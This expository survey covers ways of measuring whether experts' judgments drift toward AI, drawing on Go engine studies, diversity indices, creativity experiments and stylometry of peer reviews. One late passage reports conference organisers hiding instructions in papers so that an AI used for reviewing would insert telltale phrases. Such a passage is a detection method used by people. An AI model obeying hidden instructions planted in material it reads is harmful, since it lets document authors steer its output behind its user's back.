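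The researchers also checked whether the gap changes when a player is known to have used an engine. In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional used an AI program during an online tournament match, and she confessed two months later. Over the first 50 moves, her mean gap was 1.02 points in that match and 2.35 in her 51 other professional games. The medians were much closer, at 0.60 and 0.75, which suggests that the program mainly helped her avoid large mistakes.

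The check supports the measure but also shows that a single game is noisy. Her gaps in honest games had a standard deviation of 4.30, so the average of 50 moves has a standard error of about 0.6 if the moves are independent. Her result in the match where she cheated is only about two standard errors below her usual level. A slow change in someone's unaided play would be much smaller, so researchers would need many games to detect it.

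In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues extended the record to more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. They scored the first 60 moves of each game with KataGo, another open-source engine, and defined a move's quality as 100 minus its gap. After allowing for differences between players, they found that quality changed comparatively little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. A general improvement already under way therefore probably doesn't explain most of the rise. The result also makes it less likely that the earlier finding was specific to Leela Zero, though players could study KataGo as well.

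The 2023 study also measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that made the sequence so far different from every earlier game in the database. After the engines arrived, professionals left known sequences earlier than the previous trend would suggest. Before the engines, a new move was on average about 0.61 points worse than a familiar one, adjusting for player and move number, but afterwards it was only about 0.09 points worse. Professionals thus moved closer to the engine's standards and further from earlier human play, although many may have settled on the same new openings.

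Shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, provides some further evidence. *The Influence of Shogi AI on Professional Player's Records* (2022) reports that professionals' match rate with a shogi engine rose significantly around 2017, when strong engines began to spread.

### What else moves a match rate

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, spends most of his waking hours studying with KataGo when he prepares for a match. His match rate with a game engine is 37.5%, compared with an average of 28.5% for all players, according to *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026), an apparent repost of Michelle Kim's article for *MIT Technology Review*. The figures come from a 2022 study credited to the Korean Baduk League (baduk is Korean for Go).

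The difference of nine points may partly reflect his exceptional strength, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much more the engine has influenced him. He won all 27 of his league games in the 2021–22 season, according to Trinks, who covered Korean Go for the *E-Journal*. A player who finds better moves will match a strong engine more often, however he learned to find them.

The article does not specify the engine that the league used, its settings or the part of the game analyzed, all of which affect the result. In the 2023 study, professionals matched KataGo on about 40% of moves, even though 66 of the 71 years it covers came before AlphaGo's victory. These players are unlikely to have been more influenced by AI than the whole Korean league was in 2022. The two studies probably counted matches differently, so a match rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated.

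Forced moves are one reason for such differences. If only one move saves a large group of stones from capture, almost every professional will play it, and so will the engine. A player who gets into more fights may therefore match the engine more often even if her judgment hasn't changed. In other positions several moves are almost equally good, and a tiny difference in value decides which one the engine ranks first. *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020) plots the average and median values of all the moves the engine considered alongside the value of its best move, which shows whether the player had a real choice.

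Moves played after a game is effectively decided also distort the comparison. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen explain that most engines maximise the chance of winning, so once that chance reaches about 98% they may give up points to play safely. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) counted every move that lost more than three points as an error. Engines from computer tournaments erred on 21.0% of moves and professionals on 5.0%. Counting only the moves before either side's chance of winning exceeded 90% reduced the error rates to 2.1% for the engines and 4.4% for the professionals.

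The engine's version and amount of search also have to stay fixed. A modern engine first ranks the moves with a neural network and then searches, exploring how the game might continue after each promising move. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen analysed four complete games with four versions of KataGo's network. The top move after searching matched the network's first choice in only 53% to 64% of positions. The same human moves could therefore have quite different match rates depending on how long the engine searches. The amount of search also affects the gap, because an engine may have explored a surprising human move only a few times, which makes its estimate of that move's value unreliable. Researchers can reduce this problem by using the same amount of search for the position after the human's move and the position after the engine's move.

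According to Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, a move that loses one point of territory may lower the chance of winning by 5% early in the game and by 50% near the end. Comparing gaps in win probability from different stages of the game is therefore misleading. Engines that estimate the final score let researchers measure the loss in points instead, which Egri-Nagy and Törmänen recommend for judging human play.

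Player strength remains. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan's work on chess offers a method: estimate how often a player with a given rating would choose the engine's first move in the positions she actually faced, and compare her real match rate with that expectation. A simple formula, not Regan's own, shows how this works. Let the chance of choosing a move be proportional to

exp(−loss / s),

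where the loss is in points of win probability and a smaller s means a stronger player. For a player with s = 2, consider a position with three reasonable moves that lose 0, 0.2 and 8 points. She should choose the engine's move about 52% of the time. If the three moves lose 0, 8 and 8 points, she should choose it about 96% of the time. A weaker player with s = 8 should do so about 43% and 58% of the time.

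Across 50 positions of each kind, the stronger player would match the engine about 74 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. If she matches it 84 times, the excess is hard to explain by luck or easy positions. The test for copied exam answers uses the same logic, but here the probability of an innocent match is calculated from her strength and the position.

Ratings can mislead in a study that covers many years, because a rating measures how well someone does against other players. If all professionals improve together, their ratings may hardly change. A formula fitted to games from 2010 would then predict too few matches with the engine for 2020, and ordinary improvement would look like an excess of matches.

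### Better play or imitation

The main objection to both measures, as to raw agreement, is that they may only reflect better play. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen cite work on chess in which a cheating test flagged historic games whose players could not have had an engine. In Go, the comparison covering 300 years showed that human moves were coming closer to an engine's choices long before such engines existed.

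Together, the match rate and the gap can narrow down what has changed. Suppose a player makes 50 opening moves. Ten are forced. Another 20 offer a choice between nearly equal moves, and missing the engine's choice loses 0.2 points. The remaining 20 are demanding, and a miss loses 8 points. At first she matches the engine on all the forced moves and on eight of each of the other two kinds. Her match rate could then rise from 52% to 64% in two ways.

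| | Start | Finds more of the strong moves | Adopts the engine's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches on forced moves | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Matches on nearly equal moves | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Matches on demanding moves | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Match rate | 52% | 64% | 64% |
| Mean Human-AI Gap (points) | 1.97 | 1.01 | 1.94 |

If the player finds more of the strong moves, her gap almost halves, but we can't tell from the numbers whether she copied those moves or learned to see why they are good. If she adopts the engine's preferences among nearly equal moves, her match rate rises while the gap hardly changes. Better play explains little of that rise, so it would be stronger evidence of the engine's influence. This makes nearly equal moves some of the most useful for studying drift, although they are a nuisance in studies of skill. The evidence is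 stronger only if the engine ranks those moves in the same order each time it runs.

Memorisation is a particular worry because the improvement is mostly in the opening, where players can prepare. Researchers in the 2023 study tested for it in several ways. After removing every move that matched KataGo's choice, they still found a similar rise in quality among the remaining 60% of moves. Quality also rose in moves 21–50, although 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21. It rose too in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the engine's choices, where a memorised sequence should have ended.

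Shin and colleagues conclude that memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, and the tests do make it unlikely that simple copying accounts for everything. They are weaker evidence against engine influence in general. A player can take an idea from an engine and carry it out with a slightly different move, which the first test would count as her own. A position that is new on the whole board may contain a corner sequence she has memorised. She may also have used the engine to prepare replies to common departures from the expected moves.

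Cerioli and colleagues instead measure a feature of play that does not simply follow skill. They call it "strategic tension", and it is high when control of many parts of the board is interdependent. They divide the board into groups of connected stones and areas that neither side controls yet, and use KataGo to predict who will end up owning each point. They then place an extra stone at random and note which groups and areas change their predicted owner together. After repeating this a few times, they enter the strength of each connection in a matrix, weighted for distance and for properties such as how close a group is to capture. The tension is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, λ₁, which grows when many parts of the board are strongly linked at once.

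In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension over the first 200 moves rose significantly. It was consistently higher after 2016 than before, and came close to the level in Leela Zero's games. Among players from beginners to strong amateurs, however, tension fell as skill rose. Cerioli and colleagues therefore argue that better play alone does not explain the rise in professional games, and that professionals have adopted some of the engines' style.

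This is better evidence of a change in style than a smaller gap would be, but it still calls for caution. The rise began around 2008, long before an engine beat a top professional. Cerioli and colleagues link its start to early engines such as Crazy Stone, but a trend among human players could also have caused it. The comparison by rank also uses games from 2018 and 2019, and professionals who improve over decades may not follow the same pattern.

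The results were different for simpler habits. A mixed group of engines from computer tournaments played further from the previous move, closer to the edge and less often in contact with enemy stones than professionals did. After 2016, professionals moved slightly in the opposite direction on all three. Leela Zero was already close to human values, so there was little room to move toward it. A study that measured only distance from the edge would have found no drift toward AI, while one that measured only tension would have found a good deal. Researchers should therefore choose their features and reference model before looking at the results, because they can find drift by trying enough of them.

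### What a reviewing profession would need

Other professions rarely have records like these. To build the same measure for radiologists, a hospital would need dated decisions by identifiable readers, the exact images and patient information they had, and a reliable record of whether the software was on. It would also need decisions from before the software arrived, the date each reader began using it, and a frozen version of the software that can still read old files.

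A match rate would then be easy to calculate, but the gap also needs a value for each option. Suppose the hospital counts a needless recall as 1 unit of harm, a missed cancer as 50, and a correct decision as 0. If the software gives a film a 3% chance of cancer, the expected harm is 50 × 0.03 = 1.5 without a recall and 0.97 with one, so a radiologist who does not recall the patient has a gap of 0.53. If the software gives a 40% chance, the expected harms are 20 and 0.6, and the same decision has a gap of 19.4. As in Go, some disagreements are much more serious than others. The 50-to-1 ratio is a judgment the hospital has to make, and a different ratio would change the gaps.

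A harder problem is that the Human-AI Gap uses the same AI as the reference model and as the judge of quality. Shin, Kim and Kim defend this for Go because the engine is much stronger than any of the players they studied, and they say that an AI only at human level could not judge people's decisions with any authority. Few AI systems that need human review are so clearly better than people. Cerioli and colleagues note that even in Go, certain arrangements of stones can systematically mislead neural networks.

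The software may give only a 0.1% chance of cancer to a film that shows one. It then estimates an expected loss of 0.999 for recalling the patient and 0.05 for not recalling her. A radiologist who spots the cancer and recalls the patient gets a gap of about 0.95, as if the recall were a mistake. If years of working with the software lead the radiologist to overlook such cancers, her gap falls to zero and her record appears to improve. The hospital can avoid this error by using the frozen software only to measure resemblance and judging decisions against biopsies and later follow-up.

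## Diversity indices and what a fall in variety shows

If many reviewers drift toward the same AI, they usually agree more with one another too. Researchers can therefore look for drift in the spread of a group's answers, without putting a value on each answer as the Human-AI Gap does. The spread also matters to any hospital that has two radiologists read every mammogram, because each becomes a weaker check on the other if both have drifted toward the same software.

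### Counting the options people really use

Suppose 100 pathologists examine the same difficult slide without AI and choose among four tumour types. Forty choose type A, 30 choose B, 20 choose C and 10 choose D. All four answers occur, but the group is less divided than if 25 people had chosen each.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, is the sum of the squared shares:

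HHI = Σ p_i²,

where p_i is the share of people who choose option i. For the pathologists it is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. This is also the probability that two answers drawn at random from the group's distribution are the same, so the HHI is a kind of raw agreement among the reviewers themselves.

Dividing 1 by the HHI gives an effective number, which is the number of equally common options that would produce the same HHI. The pathologists' effective number is 1/0.30 = 3.3. An HHI of 0.005 corresponds to 200 equally common options, and an HHI of 0.05 to 20.

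Shannon diversity is another effective number. It is exp(H), where H is the Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i.

The pathologists' Shannon diversity is 3.6, slightly higher than the 3.3 derived from the HHI, because it gives more weight to rare answers. The HHI squares each share, so small shares contribute very little to it.

Both effective numbers belong to a family called Hill numbers:

D_q = (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1−q)).

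The higher q is, the more the common options count. With q = 0, the formula counts the options that anyone chose, which is four here. With q = 2, it gives 1/HHI. It is undefined at q = 1, but its value approaches the Shannon diversity as q gets close to 1. Reporting more than one of these numbers is useful because they can move in opposite directions. If a few reviewers try new answers while most settle on a single one, D_0 rises and D_2 falls.

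### Toward the AI or toward something else

These indices depend only on how many people choose each option, not on what the options are. If 70 of the 100 pathologists come to give the same answer, variety falls by the same amount whether or not that answer is the AI's, so researchers also need to measure how far the group's answers are from the AI's.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) does this for two distributions, P and Q:

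JSD = ½ Σ p_i log₂(p_i / m_i) + ½ Σ q_i log₂(q_i / m_i),

where m_i is the average of p_i and q_i, and options with a share of zero add nothing to their sum. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no option in common. The table shows two ways in which the pathologists' answers might change, and how far each result is from an AI that always answers A and from one that always answers D.

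| | Start | Most settle on A | Some take up D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologists choosing A / B / C / D | 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 | 70 / 15 / 10 / 5 | 30 / 25 / 20 / 25 |
| Shannon diversity | 3.6 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Effective number from HHI | 3.3 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| JSD from an AI that answers A | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| JSD from an AI that answers D | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

If most pathologists settle on A, they have drifted toward the first AI and away from the second, with the same loss of variety. If some take up D, they have drifted toward the second AI, but variety has risen because few of them used to consider D and it is now a fourth common answer. Variety would start to fall only if D became dominant, so a hospital that waited for a fall could miss the early drift.

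Researchers should make these comparisons one case at a time and then average the results. Suppose the radiologists and the software each recall 10% of patients. If the researchers pool all the films, the two distributions are identical and the JSD is 0, even if the radiologists and the software recall entirely different patients. Pooling also mixes variety among reviewers with variety among cases, because a hospital that receives a wider range of patients will record a wider range of diagnoses.

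Many classifiers always give the same answer to the same slide, but a language model may answer differently each time. To establish the distribution of its answers, researchers have to ask it the same question many times under fixed settings.

### Variety in free text

To measure variety in written reasons, researchers usually convert each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model produces in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them,

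cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

and the distance is 1 minus the cosine. The average distance over all pairs of texts then measures how varied they are.

The average distance between reports can hide a split. Suppose ten radiologists describe the same film, and their reports form two camps of five. Reports within a camp are identical (distance 0), and reports from different camps are unrelated (distance 1). Of the 45 pairs, 25 contain one report from each camp, so the average distance is 25/45, or about 0.56. Ten reports with no camps, where every pair is about 0.56 apart, would have the same average.

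The Vendi Score distinguishes the two situations. Researchers put the similarities between all n texts into an n × n matrix, divide it by n and calculate its eigenvalues λ_i, which add up to 1. The score is

exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i),

which is the formula for Shannon diversity with eigenvalues in place of shares. It is 2 for the two camps and 6 for the ten reports that all differ somewhat, so it works as an effective number of distinct texts.

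Both measures depend on how well the embeddings capture meaning. Two reports that differ only in whether they say "benign" or "malignant" may get similar embeddings, although they mean opposite things for the patient. Neither measure shows what the texts have converged on. To find that out, researchers need to measure the average distance between the radiologists' reports and the AI's own reports on the same films.

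### Go openings counted in two ways

Two studies of professional Go reached quite different conclusions about how engines affected variety. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined the first eight alternating moves in a corner of the board, using nearly 70,000 games from 2003 to 2021. Players have refined such patterns over centuries because a good one leaves both sides equally well placed. The researchers counted only the first corner where the players fought, since stones already on the board affect play in the other corners. They found such patterns in 52,507 games.

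Until early 2017, the four most common patterns made up about 8–13% of those played each year. After an engine called Leela became publicly available in February 2017, the top four's share rose to as much as 37%. The HHI rose about tenfold, from around 0.005 to 0.05, so the effective number of patterns fell from 200 to 20. The most popular new pattern, which had hardly ever appeared before, reached a share of 18.7%. That share adds 0.187² = 0.035 to the HHI, so this one pattern may account for most of the rise.

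Variety fell more among the top tenth of players than among the bottom tenth, although the two groups had looked similar before the engines. In 2021, the ten leading patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top group and 52.6% of those played by the bottom group. In 2003, the same patterns had made up 4.0% and 2.5%. These increases exaggerate the loss of variety, because the leading patterns of any year were usually less common in earlier years, even if the game as a whole stayed just as varied.

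Choi and colleagues conclude that players converged on the patterns that engines consider best. The concentration figures alone cannot establish this, since they would look the same if everyone had copied a human champion. By an engine's estimate, the new patterns also leave the two players' chances of winning closer to even than the old ones did, which is better evidence. Players also spent less time on their corner patterns and more on the later stages of the game, as expected if they had prepared the patterns with an engine beforehand. The study had no comparison group of players without engines and relied instead on how stable the patterns had been before 2017.

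Beheim's *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* finds a much smaller effect. It covers 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024 and counts only the first two moves of each game. There are 16,902 possible two-move openings if rotations and mirror images count as the same. Only 256 appear in the records, and eight account for 90% of games. The Shannon diversity over the whole period is 11.1.

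The variety of these openings was declining before the engines arrived. It fell from the mid-1980s to a low in 1996 and reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It rose moderately when the engines arrived. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which measures how much each year's openings differ from the previous year's, jumped in 2018 and later returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. Beheim concludes that AI caused only a modest, short-lived disruption.

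Much of the difference comes from what each study counts. Suppose players choose equally among five openings and follow each with any of 40 corner patterns, for 200 combinations. If they keep all five openings but start using only four patterns after each, the effective number of combinations falls to 20. The effective number of openings stays at five, so a study of the first two moves would find no change.

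Beheim's own data contain a hint of this. In one common opening, each player begins by taking the same kind of point in neighbouring corners. The variety of continuations from it, up to the seventh move, grew enormously in the internet era and shrank again after the engines arrived. Openings and corner patterns also changed differently before then, since the 2012 low came midway through the years when Choi and colleagues found corner patterns stable.

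How large a change looks also depends on the length of the baseline. The corner patterns changed so little between 2003 and 2016 that the jump after 2017 looks extraordinary. Beheim compares the engines' effect with four centuries of change. In the early 1930s, young professionals experimented with radically new openings, most of which disappeared after the Second World War. At one point before 1945, the Shannon diversity of openings reached 25.7. The engines' influence can easily look modest next to changes of that size, but it would still matter in a study of whether today's players have drifted.

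Beheim's use of the JSD also makes the effect look temporary, because comparing each year with the one before measures how fast openings are changing. If all players had switched to the engines' openings in 2018 and kept them, the JSD would have jumped that year and then fallen back to its usual level, even though players were still using the engines' openings. To detect drift, researchers should compare every year with two fixed distributions, the AI's choices and people's choices before the AI arrived.

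Even a fall in variety that brings people closer to an AI may have causes other than the AI. Beheim points out that modern engines taught themselves without human games and still arrived at many of the openings people already played, so people and engines can reach the same openings independently. He also links variety to how players are connected. After the Second World War, variety was highest when players formed many small communities, and it declined as they came together in a few large ones. A medical specialty could lose variety in the same way if its members all started taking the same online courses.

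### Correcting for unequal samples

Small samples miss rare choices and therefore make a group look less varied than it is. If the true HHI is h, a random sample of n decisions gives on average

h + (1 − h) / n.

With 200 equally common patterns, a sample of 100 games would give an HHI of about 0.015, as if there were only 67 patterns. A sample of 10,000 would give 0.0051, or 196 patterns. A hospital that recorded 100 judgments in its first year and 10,000 in its fifth might therefore conclude that variety had almost tripled when nobody had changed. For the HHI, there is a simple correction:

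corrected HHI = (n × HHI − 1) / (n − 1).

Sample size cannot explain the rise in HHI from 0.005 to 0.05 that Choi and colleagues found. A small sample could produce that rise only if a year's record shrank to about 22 patterns, and their data averaged over 2,700 games with patterns per year.

Shannon diversity has no equally simple correction. Beheim had only 2,930 games from 1600 to 1867 but 31,559 from 2016 to 2024, so he drew 100 games at random from each period, calculated the diversity, repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. Using equal samples makes the periods comparable but lowers all the values, because 100 games will miss most of the rare openings. Sampling also affects the JSD, which will be above 0 even if players' habits haven't changed, because two random samples of 100 games will differ slightly.

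Judgments by the same reviewer resemble one another. If one radiologist supplies half of a year's readings, her habits will make the whole group look uniform. It is safer to sample the same number of reviewers each year and the same number of judgments from each.

### Variety after the AI is taken away

Game records cannot show how variety would have developed without engines. Experimenters can come closer by giving an AI to a random subset of participants and then taking it away.

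Liu, Zhou and colleagues did this with 61 students over a week in *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024). Each day, the students spent three minutes listing creative uses for an everyday object and then proposed a solution to a product-design problem. On days 2 to 6, 31 of them had ChatGPT and 30 worked alone. Everyone worked alone on days 1 and 7, and again on day 30, when they only listed uses for a sponge. The table gives the average cosine similarity of the lists in each group, so higher figures mean less variety.

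| | Never used ChatGPT | Used ChatGPT on days 2–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2–6 | 0.30–0.48 | 0.45–0.59 |
| Day 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The gap between the groups averaged 0.13 while ChatGPT was available. It was 0.03 the day after and 0.06 a month later. The ChatGPT group's ideas had earned higher ratings during the week, but this advantage had largely disappeared by day 7, while some of the similarity remained.

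This result warrants caution for several reasons. A habit picked up in a week would normally fade, yet the gap was larger after a month than after a day. The use of different objects on the two days may have contributed. Liu and colleagues also placed the embeddings on a two-dimensional map and measured the area they covered. By this measure, the groups were equal on day 7, at 0.22 each, and differed only on day 30, at 0.23 without ChatGPT and 0.15 with it. The sample is also small. Thirty-one students form 465 pairs, and a statistical test that treats those pairs as independent makes small gaps appear significant too easily.

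Liu and colleagues describe the students' later answers as "AI-like", but they scored the students' similarity to one another, not to ChatGPT. The students may have converged on something else, such as an answering style they had all practised that week.

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger but much shorter experiment with 460 people online. Participants listed creative uses for three objects, with two minutes for each. One group worked alone. A second saw seven ideas per object from the language model GPT-4o, and a third saw seven strategies for finding ideas, which GPT-4o had adapted from a brainstorming technique called SCAMPER. After playing a computer game for a minute, everyone listed uses for a new object without help. To measure variety within a group, the researchers repeatedly drew seven of its ideas at random and calculated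 the median distance between them.

In the final round, people who had seen the strategies produced less varied ideas, both as a group and within their own lists. Their ideas were also less original than those of people who had worked alone. The researchers found no such narrowing among people who had seen ready-made ideas. Many may have preferred to think of their own ideas, since they submitted nearly two fewer per object than they had seen.

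A way of working may therefore carry over more easily than particular answers. A radiologist might forget every mark the software made and still search films in the order she learned from it. However, SCAMPER was a human technique before GPT-4o adapted it, and no group in the experiment learned the strategies from a person. People may think more alike after learning the same technique, whether a person or an AI teaches it.

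Later research has mostly found a loss of variety too. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), a meta-analysis of 61 results from 19 studies, finds a small but significant loss when people create with AI. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper with the same numbers of studies and results, puts the loss at about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.334). The loss was greatest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. Expert review is closer to solving a defined problem than to an open-ended task such as listing uses for a sponge. But a diagnosis can be right or wrong, so some loss of variety among pathologists may mean that more of them are right.

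Only a few of the 19 studies gave people a new task after they had used the AI. Those few suggest that the loss of variety carries over to the new task, but de Rooij and Biskjaer call the evidence preliminary (quoted in Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*).

Dolan also describes an experiment by Wenger and Kenett in which 22 chatbots and 102 people took the same creativity tests. The chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's. Someone whose answers drift toward one chatbot's will therefore probably move closer to the others' too, so a shrinking distance to a particular chatbot is weak evidence that it influenced her.

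## Stylometry of reviewers' written and spoken reasons

Reviewers usually have to explain their decisions. A radiologist dictates a report on each mammogram, and a scientist reviewing a conference paper writes several paragraphs to justify a score. The organisation knows who wrote each text and when, and many archives go back to before chatbots existed. Stylometry turns these texts into counts, such as how often a person uses a certain word. It measures how people write, whereas the embeddings described earlier are meant to capture what they mean.

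### Words that became too common

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed a method from research on pandemic deaths, which compares the deaths in a year with the number expected from earlier years. They did the same with words in 15.1 million abstracts of biomedical papers. For each word, they extended the trend from 2021 to 2022 in a straight line to 2024 and calculated

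δ = p − q and r = p / q,

where p is the share of 2024 abstracts that contain the word and q is the share expected from the trend.

Suppose "notably" appeared in 3.0% of a hospital's mammogram reports in 2021 and 3.2% in 2022. Extending that trend gives 3.6% for 2024. If the word appears in 9.6% of that year's reports, the gap δ is 6 percentage points and the ratio r is 2.7. But with 500 reports a year, the gap is only about 1.9 standard errors from zero, mainly because extending a line from two noisy points magnifies their errors. Kobak and colleagues had more than a million abstracts a year, so this was little problem for them.

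They found "delves" in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. Ratios like this are useful for finding rare words, while the difference between actual and expected shares is useful for finding common ones, such as "potential", whose share of abstracts was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. In earlier years, most words with a sudden excess were tied to a subject, such as "ebola" or "pandemic", but in 2024 nearly all of them were style words. This distinction is also useful for reviewers' reports, because a new scanner or guideline will introduce new technical terms whether or not anyone uses AI.

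The researchers also counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. A set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "within", gave a gap of 13.4 percentage points, and a set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6. They concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024.

The true share of AI-edited texts can be much higher than the gap between the observed share of texts containing a word (p) and the expected share (q), because some AI-edited texts would have contained the word anyway. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) therefore uses (p − q) / (1 − q) as the lower limit. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of the abstracts studied, compared with an expected 33%, so the gap is 17 points but the lower limit is 0.17 / 0.67 = 25%. Using the set of words that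 gave the highest reliable limit, the paper estimates that 89% of full papers from that month showed signs of AI-assisted writing.

### Distance in common words

A single reviewer may write "delve" only twice a year, so rare words say little about her. Burrows's Delta uses the most common words instead, such as "the" and "of", which people choose without much thought. The literary scholar John Burrows introduced it in 2002 to help identify the authors of disputed texts. It first expresses the frequency of each word in text A as a distance from the average of a reference group:

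z_i(A) = (f_i(A) − μ_i) / σ_i,

where f_i(A) is the frequency of word i in text A, and μ_i and σ_i are its mean and standard deviation across the group. The difference between texts A and B is then

Delta(A, B) = (1/n) Σ |z_i(A) − z_i(B)|,

where n is the number of words compared, often a hundred or more. The made-up example below uses three, with frequencies per 1,000 words.

| Word | Radiologists before AI: mean (standard deviation) | AI | One radiologist, 2021 | Same radiologist, 2026 |
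|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50 (5) | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| of | 30 (4) | 26 | 32 | 30 |
| with | 12 (2) | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| Delta from the AI | | 0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The radiologist has moved closer to the AI. To find out whether she has moved toward this AI in particular, researchers would also need her Delta from a comparator model and from colleagues who use neither model.

Delta needs a lot of text. A 150-word report contains "the" about 7.5 times on average, but chance alone can easily make the count 5 or 10. The difference between those counts is 33 per 1,000 words, more than six times the standard deviation between radiologists in the example. With 10,000 words, the chance variation falls to about 2 per 1,000, so researchers should pool many reports from each year. They should also compare only similar reports, since a new reporting template can change the frequency of "the" more than any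 AI does.

### Estimating how much an AI wrote

Peer review, in which researchers assess one another's papers before publication, was the subject of an early large study. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, treated the reviews submitted to a conference as a mixture,

(1 − α)P + αQ,

where P is the distribution of words in human reviews, Q the distribution in AI reviews, and α the share that comes from an AI. They estimated P from reviews written before ChatGPT and Q from reviews that they had a language model write from the same instructions. They then looked for the α that made the new reviews most probable, which is the value that maximises

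Σ log((1 − α)P(x_i) + αQ(x_i)),

with x_i as the individual sentences. To keep this manageable, they recorded only which adjectives each sentence contained.

α can be calculated from a single word. If an adjective appears in 1% of human sentences, 11% of AI sentences and 2% of sentences in the new reviews, α is (2 − 1) / (11 − 1) = 10%.

When Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of known composition, it was off by less than 2.4 percentage points. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the estimate rose from 1.6% before ChatGPT to 10.6% for 2024. Across four conferences it ranged from 6.5% to 16.9%, but journals of the *Nature* group showed no significant rise. When the researchers had ChatGPT correct only the typos and grammar of human reviews, the estimate hardly rose. Having ChatGPT expand a human reviewer's bullet points into full text raised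 the estimate about as much as having it write the review.

### Written by an AI or written like one

These methods are poorly suited to a study of drift because a report may sound like an AI because an AI wrote it, which reveals little about how the reviewer would write or judge alone. In the one-word example, if reviewers wrote everything themselves but had come to use the adjective twice as often, it would also appear in 2% of sentences, and the formula would still give 10%.

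Kobak and colleagues say they cannot distinguish AI-edited text from text by people who have picked up AI words, but they expect the second effect to be much smaller and slower. Holzwarth and colleagues agree, and add that some people now avoid words that readers associate with AI. The further they extend the pre-ChatGPT trend, the less certain they are of how people would write today without AI.

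Pangram, a company that sells an AI-text detector, classified 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 (15,899) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. To check for false positives, it ran the detector on reviews from 2022 and found none classified as fully AI-generated.

Some independent evidence supports Pangram's labels. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found 58 cases in which authors at ICLR 2026 publicly accused a reviewer of submitting an AI-generated review. Pangram had classified 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated and only two as fully human. Authors probably complain about the most obvious cases, so this doesn't show how well Pangram detects subtler ones.

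*Sem-Detect* (2026) compared its own detector with Pangram's on reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers and got a very different figure for fully AI-generated reviews.

| | Fully AI-generated | Human text refined by AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram's detector | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Both methods find AI involvement in more than half of the reviews. Their results differ mainly on whether the AI wrote the review or only reworked it, and nobody knows the true answer for these reviews.

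AI text has probably spread to journals as well since Liang and colleagues looked. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) surveys detection studies and lists an estimate for 2025 of about 20% at ICLR and 12% at *Nature Communications*, up from almost none before 2022. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) also found a steady rise at ICLR from 2022 to 2025. Its classifier made no mistakes on 320 real and artificial ICLR reviews, but this was an easy test because it had been trained on the same reviews.

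Banning AI does not guarantee human text. For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned some reviewers from using AI and let others use a language model to understand papers and polish their reviews, but not to judge the papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reproduces these policies. The organisers also hid instructions in the papers that made an AI insert telltale phrases. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that they caught about 2% of authors, who also had to review at this conference. This method would miss anyone who rewrote the AI's text, so more authors may have used AI.

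Contamination on this scale can easily hide a change in how people write. Suppose that AI writes 20% of the reviews and the adjective from the example appears in 11% of AI sentences. If human reviewers use it in 1% of their sentences, its overall frequency is 3.0%. If their use rises to 1.2%, a considerable change in style, the overall frequency is 3.16%. But the overall frequency would reach 3.2% with no change in human writing if AI wrote 22% of the reviews instead of 20%. Detectors that put the fully AI-generated share at 5% and 24% are far too imprecise to distinguish between these explanations.

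### Evidence from speech

People can't paste text into a spontaneous conversation, so a rise in AI-associated words there is better evidence that human language has changed than a rise in writing. Conference talks are weaker evidence than spontaneous conversation because many speakers prepare a script, which an AI may have written. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 30,000 machine-learning papers with 1,000 talks from the same community and found that words such as "significant" had become more frequent in both the abstracts and the talks.

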